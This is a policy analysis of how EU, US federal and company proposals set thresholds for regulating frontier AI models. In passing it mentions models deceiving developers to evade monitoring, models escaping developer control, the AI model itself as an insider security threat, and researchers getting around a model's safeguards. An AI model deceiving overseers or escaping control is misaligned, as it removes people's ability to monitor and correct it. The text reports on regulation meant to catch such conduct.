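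Each provider must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outside groups about as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and strong existing attack tools. They must also include insiders, a term that covers senior researchers, infiltrators and the AI model itself. The Code therefore requires more protection against insiders than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did. A provider does not have to protect a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

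The Code also adds outside evaluation, though the evaluators cannot block a release. Besides the exception for similarly safe models, a provider may go without outside evaluators if it searched early and could not find qualified ones. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, it must give independent evaluators free access to the strongest version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, and it may not retaliate against those who publish findings in good faith.

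The most important decision the Code leaves to signatories is how much risk to accept. They have to "describe and justify" their criteria, but the Code doesn't limit their choice with any number or description. Two signatories could therefore set very different tiers for the same danger, as developers can under California's SB 53. The Code is stricter than SB 53 about whether a developer can proceed. A signatory that misses its own standard must not, whereas SB 53 only requires a developer to review its safeguards when making the decision. However, the Code requires less public disclosure. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risk, while SB 53 makes large developers publish the framework itself.

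### What the drafts took from the companies

The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the groups that wrote the Code. The European Commission announced the experts' first draft on November 14, 2024, in *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024).

That version, the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), already contained the central mechanism. The chairs proposed "if-then" requirements, under which a model with capability X would need safeguards Y. They asked providers to sort dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk into "tiers of severity", including at least one where the risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul had promised to set thresholds in nearly the same terms six months earlier.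 The chairs drew on those commitments, which they listed among their sources along with existing best practices.

A smaller clue points to Anthropic. The first draft gave every fourfold increase in "effective compute" as an example of when to test a model during training. Anthropic had used the same figure and term since its first policy in 2023.

One of the vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung, had also helped to write *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which recommended compute as a first filter and capability as the main trigger for safeguards. The Act and the Code together come close to that arrangement. The evidence for influence is the drafters' own statement, shared wording and Anderljung's work on both the paper and the Code. This is better evidence than exists for most of the US laws, though it supports the influence of company frameworks in general more firmly than that of Anthropic in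 particular.

In the first draft, the chairs asked readers what the tiers should be and whether a standard was forming. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have moved toward a standard by having providers define their tiers, where possible, "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". Providers would also have followed any guidance from the AI Office, including on what level of risk was unacceptable. This could have led to something like a single set of safety levels for the industry, but the draft also let providers define tiers by harmful scenarios, expected harm or scale of use instead of capability.

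In the final text, the EU's drafters made capability a compulsory part of every tier. They also dropped the common scale and left each company to decide where its tiers began. California's legislators had moved in the opposite direction on capability, removing it from SB 1047's coverage test as that bill advanced.

The Code's approach to security changed twice during drafting. The first draft would have required stronger security at higher tiers. After readers asked for something more concrete, the second draft set a single level, SL3, for every model with systemic risk. SL3 is a benchmark from the research organization RAND for resisting well-resourced non-state attackers. METR still used SL3 as the minimum in a sample framework based on the third draft. The final version replaced the fixed benchmark with each provider's Security Goal, which still covers outside attackers and insiders. Providers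 may also phase in the security measures as a model's capabilities grow, which restores part of the first draft's approach.

Other changes made the Code shorter. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 16 commitments for these models, and the final chapter has ten, partly because the drafters merged several. The second draft called for a timeline, with milestones, for every tier a provider had not reached, while the final chapter covers only the next tier. The drafters also closed a loophole in the first draft, which would have let a company that had hit its own condition for stopping continue after presenting a cost-benefit analysis. The final rule on proceeding has no exception for competition from careless rivals, unlike Anthropic's policy, which has one in a footnote.

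### METR's combined template

In August 2025 METR published a sample framework for an imaginary developer, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on METR's survey of company frameworks. Since the Code does not prescribe any tiers, METR had to supply its own examples:

- **Cyberattack:** the model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.
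- **Chemical and biological weapons:** the model can give non-experts guidance that makes an attack with more than 100 deaths significantly more likely to succeed.
- **Automated AI research:** the model can complete, half the time, machine learning projects that take experts eight hours or more, or it can more than double the speed of researchers' work.

Each tier has its own safeguards. A developer would need SL3 security before building a model that reached the weapons tier. Before releasing it, the developer would have to check the identity of users who wanted its advanced chemical and biological abilities, and confirm that thousands of hours of attempted attacks had produced no universal jailbreak.

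METR's method for measuring the weapons tier relies on precautions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each already taken because a model might have reached such a threshold. METR presumes that any model with similar scores on biology benchmarks has reached it too, unless better evidence shows otherwise. This would make different companies' tiers easier to compare, which the final Code does not require. METR's entry for harmful manipulation begins by noting that a measurable tier "should be defined".

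In November METR revised the template to cover California's SB 53, so a developer could use one document for both the Code and the statute. METR marked which passages came from each. The template shows how compatible the Code, the statute and the companies' schemes are, but it was written after the Code, so it cannot show what the Code's drafters relied on. METR warned that it did not believe the revised template was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels.

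Other researchers, including Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, have compared the Code with company practice measure by measure. By November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) had also compared frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI against the Code's measures.

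### What signing does, and who signed

The duties in Article 55 apply to every provider of a model with systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) tells providers that they can rely on the Code's Safety and Security chapter to meet them. A company that does not sign the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, which need not include capability tiers because the Act does not mention them.

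Even if a company signs the Code, the Commission could find its tiers too lax to satisfy Article 55. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Papadatos overstates the effect of signing by describing it as giving a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume a company following the Code was obeying the law. The Act reserves this presumption for formal European standards.

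The Code may also matter to companies that have not signed it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter would be an obvious standard for regulators to use when assessing a non-signatory's alternative approach.

The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to METR's guide to frontier AI rules. Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral also signed. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Its choice suggests that capability tiers were not the main obstacle for companies that disliked the Code. xAI already had its own risk framework,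 and its complaints were about the other chapters, especially copyright.

### Criticism and the chairs' replies

Much of the companies' pressure was about the timing and burden of the rules. Papadatos cites a letter from 46 chief executives who wanted a two-year pause in the rules for general-purpose models, and notes that the US government had also pushed back against the Code.

The chairs eased some of the demands on companies during the drafting. The first version would have required a company to send the AI Office the same safety report it used for its own decisions. Respondents objected that company lawyers might then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The chairs dropped the requirement and asked only for the reasoning behind the company's decision. They also made clear that companies did not need a government's permission to proceed and only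 had to disclose whether outsiders had a part in the decision.

Some respondents wanted more detail on which safeguards a company must install. The chairs added a list of measures for companies to consider but would not make it mandatory. They argued that a fixed set could become outdated or even counterproductive, and that companies should match their safeguards to the risk. This argument is reasonable for safeguards, which change quickly. It is less convincing for the level of acceptable risk, which depends on how much danger the public should bear and has little to do with the latest technical methods.

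Papadatos gave feedback on the drafts and calls the result a "massive step in the right direction", but he also makes this criticism, out of concern for safety. He accepts that regulators would find it hard to set thresholds for every risk now, but thinks future rules should set them, as aviation rules do. He also criticizes the gap for models used only in-house, and warns that the Act's fines may not deter companies that already spend far more than they earn.

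In a statement released with the final text, the chairs raised one main concern, the Act's compute threshold. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. They urged the Commission to revise the threshold and explore alternatives based on capability. They had warned in their first two drafts that a larger group of models might need more detailed tiers, with the heaviest duties for the most dangerous models.

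The chairs also wanted regular reviews of the chapter, perhaps every two years, and a much larger AI Office, with 100 people in its AI safety unit. Staffing affects the tiers because a company can satisfy the Code with a lenient tier and a well-written justification unless someone at the AI Office has the time and technical knowledge to challenge it.

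## How do United States federal bills and executive actions sort models and developers?

Congress has not passed an equivalent of the EU's rules for frontier models. The main bill before it in late 2026 is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced on July 23. The bill sorts developers into three tiers by training compute, revenue and spending. Capability matters only afterward, when a developer writes its safety framework, an outside evaluator judges it, or the Secretary of Commerce considers suspending a model. The Trump administration acted more directly in June 2026, when it restricted exports of particular Anthropic models.

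### The three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines frontier models and frontier developers almost exactly as California's SB 53 does, with the same compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The released text misprints this number as "10✖26", but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from sponsor Lori Trahan's office gives the intended figure.

All three tiers share that compute threshold. Money separates them, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

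| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework; yearly audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by a licensed evaluator, with a report at least every six months |

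Both sums include a developer's affiliates, cover the previous 36 months and are recalculated on the first day of each month. The lower revenue test therefore works out at about $17 million a year, far below the $500 million a year in the state laws. "AI spending" means everything a company pays to develop, train, modify, secure or evaluate AI of any kind, so money spent on safety testing counts toward a higher tier. The definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it would miss a lab that a large technology company owns directly.

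In the lowest tier, the transparency report covers much the same basic facts as California's. It must also include the results of any risk assessments made under the developer's framework, but developers in this tier do not need to have a framework. Developers in every tier must report thefts of model weights, losses of control, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If lives are in imminent danger, developers must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Fines can reach $1 million per violation for each day it continues. Unlike the fines in California and New York, they apply to even the smallest frontier developer.

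A large developer must publish a framework and follow it. Once a year it must hire an auditor to check whether it has "substantially complied". It may not develop or run a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file at the Commerce Department. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so although the requirement resembles licensing, it does not depend on what the company's models can do.

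### A lab with $5 billion in spending and few sales

Suppose a lab has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Over the past 36 months, it has had $20 million in revenue and spent $5 billion on AI. Its spending is five times the minimum for the large tier, but a developer must also meet a revenue test, which the lab fails. It therefore stays in the lowest tier and does not have to write a framework, set capability thresholds or hire an auditor. A competitor with $51 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending would have to do all three.

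If the lab's sales passed $50 million, it would have to publish a framework within 90 days or by one year after enactment, whichever came later. It could then stay in the middle tier for a long time, since a lab that had spent $60 billion would avoid the top tier as long as its revenue over three years did not exceed $5 billion.

The sponsors defend the tiers by pointing to differences in developers' size. "Not every AI developer should be regulated the same way," said Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That argument supports the spending test, which already excludes almost every startup, but it is a poor reason to add a revenue test, because a lab that can spend $5 billion on AI can afford to write a safety framework.

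A better defense of the revenue test is that low revenue suggests few customers, and therefore fewer chances for misuse. But a thief can steal the weights of a model nobody has bought, and a model can escape its developer's control before release. The bill treats internal use as a source of catastrophic risk and requires large developers to report on it. The revenue test could exempt a wealthy lab that keeps its best model in-house, which is the kind of company those reports are meant for.

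The spending test can also reduce a company's duties compared with state law. A frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $300 million in annual AI spending is subject to California's full duties. It would spend $900 million over 36 months, just short of the federal minimum, so the FRONTIER Act would place it in the lowest tier. The act would also bar states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk duties, so the company would no longer have to publish a framework.

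The federal bill's ban on state rules protects more companies than the bill's duties cover, because the ban applies to anyone who builds an AI model, with no minimum compute. The efficient rival from the earlier example, whose dangerous model fell below the compute threshold, would have no duties under the bill, and a state could not require it to disclose its test results.

The FRONTIER Act assigns developers to tiers by size, though their duties concern catastrophic risk. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, calls the scheme "risk-based".

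### Where capability comes in

A large developer's framework must explain how the company identifies "risk thresholds" for judging whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". These are capability thresholds in the sense used for Anthropic's policy, and the developer chooses them, as in California. The federal list of subjects is slightly shorter than California's, with no separate item on applying mitigations and no mention of thresholds with several tiers. However, the bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation and review them every year. The Under Secretary might use that power to require particular thresholds, but the bill would not make this mandatory.

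The federal definition of catastrophic risk may exclude some of what companies test for. Helping with a weapon counts only if the assistance "is not publicly available", and the definition excludes information available elsewhere in substantially similar form. Anthropic's bioweapons trial of Opus 4 measured how much the model improved the plans of people who already had internet access. Much of that improvement could come from finding, selecting and explaining public material. A developer could argue that such help falls outside the definition, even if it would cross the company's own threshold.

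The top tier goes further than any of the state laws. A very large developer must hire an independent verification organization (IVO), an evaluator licensed by the Under Secretary. The middle tier's yearly auditor checks only whether a company followed its framework, while an IVO also judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. California's law doesn't assign that judgment to any outsider. If Anthropic were in the top tier, an IVO could conclude that an uplift limit of 2.8 times was too lenient, or that a trial with groups of eight to ten people was too small to rely on.

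The process has several steps:

1. The IVO sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time.
2. The company has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations.
3. The IVO has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.
4. The company sends the Under Secretary the opinion and a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving the report.

An IVO must also issue a supplemental report within seven days if it concludes that "emergent model capabilities" or other news have invalidated an earlier favorable finding. This is a capability-based escalation trigger, but it applies only to the richest developers, and its immediate result is another report. The bill does not itself require a company to follow the recommendations, but leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action".

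IVOs have some reason to be strict, since one can lose its license if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it shows that it had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. But an IVO is immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, and it works for a client that chose it, although the Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest.

An IVO judges mitigation acceptable if a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". Nothing in Anthropic's safety levels resembles this standard. A very useful model could pass while posing more danger than a less useful one that failed. The standard is a risk threshold, so it is hard to estimate in the way Koessler and colleagues identified. A new model's expected benefits are hardly easier to estimate, and the company selling it will have the most optimistic estimates.

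### When Commerce could suspend a model

The bill's strongest power applies to all three tiers, including the lab with $20 million in revenue. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that reaches that conclusion about a client's model must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

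The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days and needs only a preliminary determination. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. It can then demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only after a new finding, and the company can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. Fines for disobeying an order can reach $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

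An order can depend on whether "specified safeguards" are in place. For example, Commerce could forbid a company to release a model until the company had protected the weights against a certain kind of attacker. This would resemble an AI safety level, in which a dangerous ability triggers a required set of protections. But Anthropic states its thresholds before it builds the model, whereas the Secretary could decide after the danger had appeared. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish methods for assessing such risks, but if the Secretary has published them, the final finding must include an assessment that applies them.

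The bill also defines "imminent" loosely. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, even if the harm is far off. A Secretary could therefore suspend almost any model that gives serious help with weapons. A company would reply that Congress must have meant something by "imminent", and the court would have to decide.

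Unlike the coverage tests, the emergency power accounts for distillation. Unless the order provides otherwise, a suspension also covers later models trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs, regardless of their training compute, so a company could not avoid it by distilling the model into a smaller one.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but may not lower them. The thresholds must be reviewed at least every two years to determine "whether an increase is warranted".

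This limit fits badly with the bill's stated purpose for the power. The Under Secretary is supposed to set the thresholds to cover the developers and models that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. Suppose better algorithms give a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations a dangerous ability that once required 10²⁶. The bill's criteria would favor a threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ or less, but the Under Secretary could not set one. Lori Trahan's office describes the power as a way to "reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk", yet raising a threshold can only reduce the number of developers it covers.

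Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering a compute threshold over time for this reason, whereas Anthropic asked California in 2024 to let a state agency raise the threshold in SB 1047.

There is a case for letting an appointed official raise the thresholds but not lower them. Inflation and growing AI budgets will push more companies over fixed dollar amounts, and raising those amounts would keep the upper tiers for the biggest firms. The rule also stops the official from extending the act to companies that Congress chose to exclude. These arguments are stronger for the dollar thresholds than for compute. If training runs below the compute threshold start to produce dangerous models, Congress, which has not yet passed this act, would have to pass another law to cover them.

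### The draft behind the bill, and its prospects

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026 and that also dealt with AI's effects on workers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that they had not formally introduced it. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft put the heaviest scrutiny on the biggest companies. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year.

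The two texts differ most clearly in how they limit state law. The draft would have blocked for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The FRONTIER Act blocks state requirements in only three areas (transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting) but sets no end date. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times, and a safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

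Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have a separate AI bill. In mid-September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on it. The next day, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the November midterms was essentially gone.

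The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a record from September, lists only one action, the bill's referral on July 23 to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Other AI bills had moved further by then, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, which Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

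### What the executive branch did in June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, two days before the draft act appeared. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) says the order set up a voluntary framework for frontier developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. According to The Daily Signal, the order asks some companies to give the government 30 days to review a frontier model before releasing it.

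President Biden's 2023 executive order made reporting compulsory, so it needed a test that companies could use to determine in advance whether they had to report. A voluntary review can start from a model's capabilities, because no company faces a penalty if the boundary is unclear, but a developer with an alarming model can decline to take part.

The Commerce Department was less deferential to Anthropic and that same month sent it an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular firm that it needs a license to export particular items. Mills reports that the letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, came after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards, and was the first direct use of US export controls on model weights.

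By that account, Commerce restricted specific models because their protections proved weak, which is close to the logic of safety levels. The remedy fits that logic less well, because an export license controls who may receive a model abroad, while the same weakness could also help someone inside the United States. The letter is also poor evidence that Anthropic's policy influenced the government, since officials could worry about a model with weak safeguards without having read any company's framework.

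Acting against one company at a time has its own drawbacks. In a commentary on the draft FRONTIER Act, LawAI, a legal research institute, objected that federal officials responding to one AI company had improvised, relied on legal powers not designed for frontier AI, and given the company no due process. The act would address much of this through written findings, deadlines and hearings. It would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But if the Commerce Department justified another export letter on ordinary national security grounds, it could argue that the act's procedures did not apply.

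## Which thresholds have frontier developers asked lawmakers to adopt?

Anthropic and OpenAI both use capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks, but Anthropic has proposed that lawmakers use computation and money to determine which developers a law covers. OpenAI has asked lawmakers for capability thresholds without saying where to set them. The companies have also had to say who could stop a dangerous model, and in 2026 that question caused a bigger dispute than any FLOP or revenue threshold.

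### Anthropic's requests in 2024 and 2025

In October 2024, a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation*. The essay proposed a law requiring each frontier developer to publish a policy like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with capability thresholds and matching safeguards. Developers would also publish risk evaluations of each new generation of models, and someone would check that their statements were true. The law would have required capability tiers but let each company write its own.

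In June 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, asked for federal transparency rules instead. Anthropic followed with a detailed proposal in July. It suggested applying the rules to companies above a certain size, measured as around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending.

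Within weeks, the California committee that amended SB 53 adopted the revenue figure but not the spending alternative, so a lab that spent heavily but had little revenue stayed outside the bill's main duties. When Anthropic endorsed the bill that September, it defended the exemption for smaller companies partly by arguing that they were "less likely to develop powerful models". It was treating a company's size as an indicator of danger as well as of its ability to comply.

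### The Advanced AI Framework

By June 2026 Anthropic had concluded that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient", in the words of Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The company now wanted governments to have legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases. Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework, under which a developer would have to meet both of these tests to be subject to the rules:

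- it develops models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The compute threshold in Anthropic's 2026 proposal is a tenth of the one in the three state laws and equal to the EU's. The revenue threshold matches the one in the state laws, including California's, and is five times what Anthropic had suggested a year earlier. California had taken a number from Anthropic in July 2025.

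Anthropic describes covered models as those with "strong enough capabilities to pose catastrophic risks", but neither test measures a capability. The company says it based the thresholds on its current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model, and it expects that understanding to go out of date. It says a threshold based on capabilities "may make sense" as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, but it doesn't name a capability or say who would test for it. Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the coverage criteria at least once a year, more often than the FRONTIER Act requires, and it doesn't limit that review to raising the thresholds.

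Once a developer is covered, its obligations depend more on what its models can do. It would have to publish a system card when it released a model materially more capable than its earlier ones in any of four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. It would also have to publish one for a comparable model with weaker safeguards. An independent evaluator would review the developer's risk reports and state publicly whether it agreed with the developer's assessment of the level of risk.

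Anthropic was less sure how a government should block a model, and offered several options. In one, an agency could act if the developer had skipped a required report or if the evaluator was unqualified, biased or short of time and access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards in place. The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing more covered models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. An optional limit would prevent the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. Its decision would then depend mostly on the evaluator's opinion, since a developer has little reason to report that its own product is too dangerous to sell.

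### The draft bill

Politico published a draft federal bill on October 16, 2026 that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the company said that the bill represented the proposals in its framework. The test for blocking a model, however, was much narrower than the framework's "significant risk". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, lists three conditions:

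1. The risk is foreseeable and imminent.
2. It involves the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a federal court before it could block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

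Anthropic's own policy put the burden of proof on the developer. It called for stricter safeguards when the company could not rule out a danger, as with Claude Opus 4. Commerce could hardly have won a court order under the draft bill on that basis. Some difference is reasonable, because a court order is coercive, unlike a company's caution about its own product. But a government could have far more evidence of danger than a safety level requires and still fail the bill's test.

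The draft also barred every other federal agency and official from suspending a model, and Hashim says it was written to stop state legislatures and courts from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get an order against a model than it is under existing law. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, Commerce could issue an order first and defend it afterward.

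Evaluators would register with Commerce and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The draft did not require a license and let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so changing either would take another act of Congress. The June framework had allowed for agency rules to keep guidance up to date. But Hashim thinks the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research improve on the FRONTIER Act.

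### Anthropic's reply and a new list

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply. Cimino said the company would revise the language on state law and make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He agreed that the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody uses the power when it is needed. He also said the draft would leave the government's national security powers and export controls in place.

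He described the aim as letting Commerce ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". AI safety levels follow the same logic, and a bill could have used those words as its test. The draft's conditions instead concerned the size and imminence of the harm.

Cimino defended the death and damage figures by saying they came directly from California law, though he thought it was probably time to reconsider them. But that law, SB 53, uses the figures to define the risks a developer must assess and report. A high figure does limited harm there, because a company that studies how its model might help with a biological weapon will also learn about smaller attacks. If the same figure is a condition for a court order, it could decide the case. Mowshowitz, who blogs as TheZvi, said the government should be able to stop a frontier AI model first and argue later,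 because some mistakes cannot be undone. He added that the government's only source of information inside a lab would probably be an evaluator the lab had chosen.

Anthropic changed its position again on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and control over the pace of progress. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block models that present "an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial releases, and would follow a well-defined administrative process. "Unacceptable" is a much lower threshold than "foreseeable and imminent", but it is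 also vaguer.

One of the five principles comes close to a capability-based trigger for stricter rules. Amodei suggested a waiting period during which a model with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier models could not help build its successors. This trigger would not depend on a fixed level of danger, and he did not say how to measure the difference in capabilities. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

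On December 7 Amodei posted about the leaked draft again. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, says he accepted that the text should not have looked like a complete bill and that its limits on state law were too broad. He now said federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. He also said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). That account is hard to reconcile with the company's October statement that the bill represented its framework, but it makes the draft weaker evidence of what Amodei himself wants than the June framework or the November essay.

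### OpenAI's undefined capability line

OpenAI asked for a capability threshold before any company had published a safety framework. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain level of capability. He said a compute threshold would be the easiest to apply but might have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model could do, which he thought was harder but more accurate. An OpenAI blog post that month proposed international oversight above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, and no such regulation for models well below it.

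In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI instead urged California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The proposal would have aligned state law with other regimes and made a company's existing commitments matter more than the capability or size of its models.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published on June 2, returns to thresholds based on capability. It has three layers. The first is a set of basic duties that would build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and Congress would then override state laws on the same risks. Under the second, the "most capable" models would need an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, before public release. Under the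 third, developers above "specified capability thresholds" would also face periodic assessments by outside organizations certified by CAISI.

OpenAI did not specify those thresholds. It left CAISI to work with developers and others on the measurements, including ways to track progress toward AI that improves itself. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) warns that whoever defines such a benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. She would accept technical advice from the companies as long as a public body had the final say over the methods.

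Even if a model scored high, the developer would decide whether to release it. CAISI could recommend safeguards, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, even for lack of staff, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan suggests a limited extension instead, because the requirement would otherwise be weakest when the agency was busiest. The 2026 blueprint expressly rejects the government veto that Altman's 2023 licensing proposal would have created.

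In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on capability (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). That month it also supported the outside reviews in the FRONTIER Act (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). This support suggests that OpenAI would accept the act's compute, revenue and spending tests in practice, even if it prefers a different trigger.

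### Microsoft, Google, Meta and the investors

Microsoft argued for capability-based thresholds in more detail than OpenAI did. Its May 2023 report, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, proposed licenses for highly capable models and for the data centers that run them. Microsoft called training compute a workable but imperfect measure that was unlikely to last. It argued that a threshold defined by dangerous capabilities would last longer but be more complex.

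In comments to the US government in June 2023, Google favored having existing regulators oversee AI in their own industries, with technical guidance from a central body, rather than creating a single licensing agency. In 2025 it asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Meta's public arguments have mostly concerned open models. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that governments should regulate applications of AI but not research and development.

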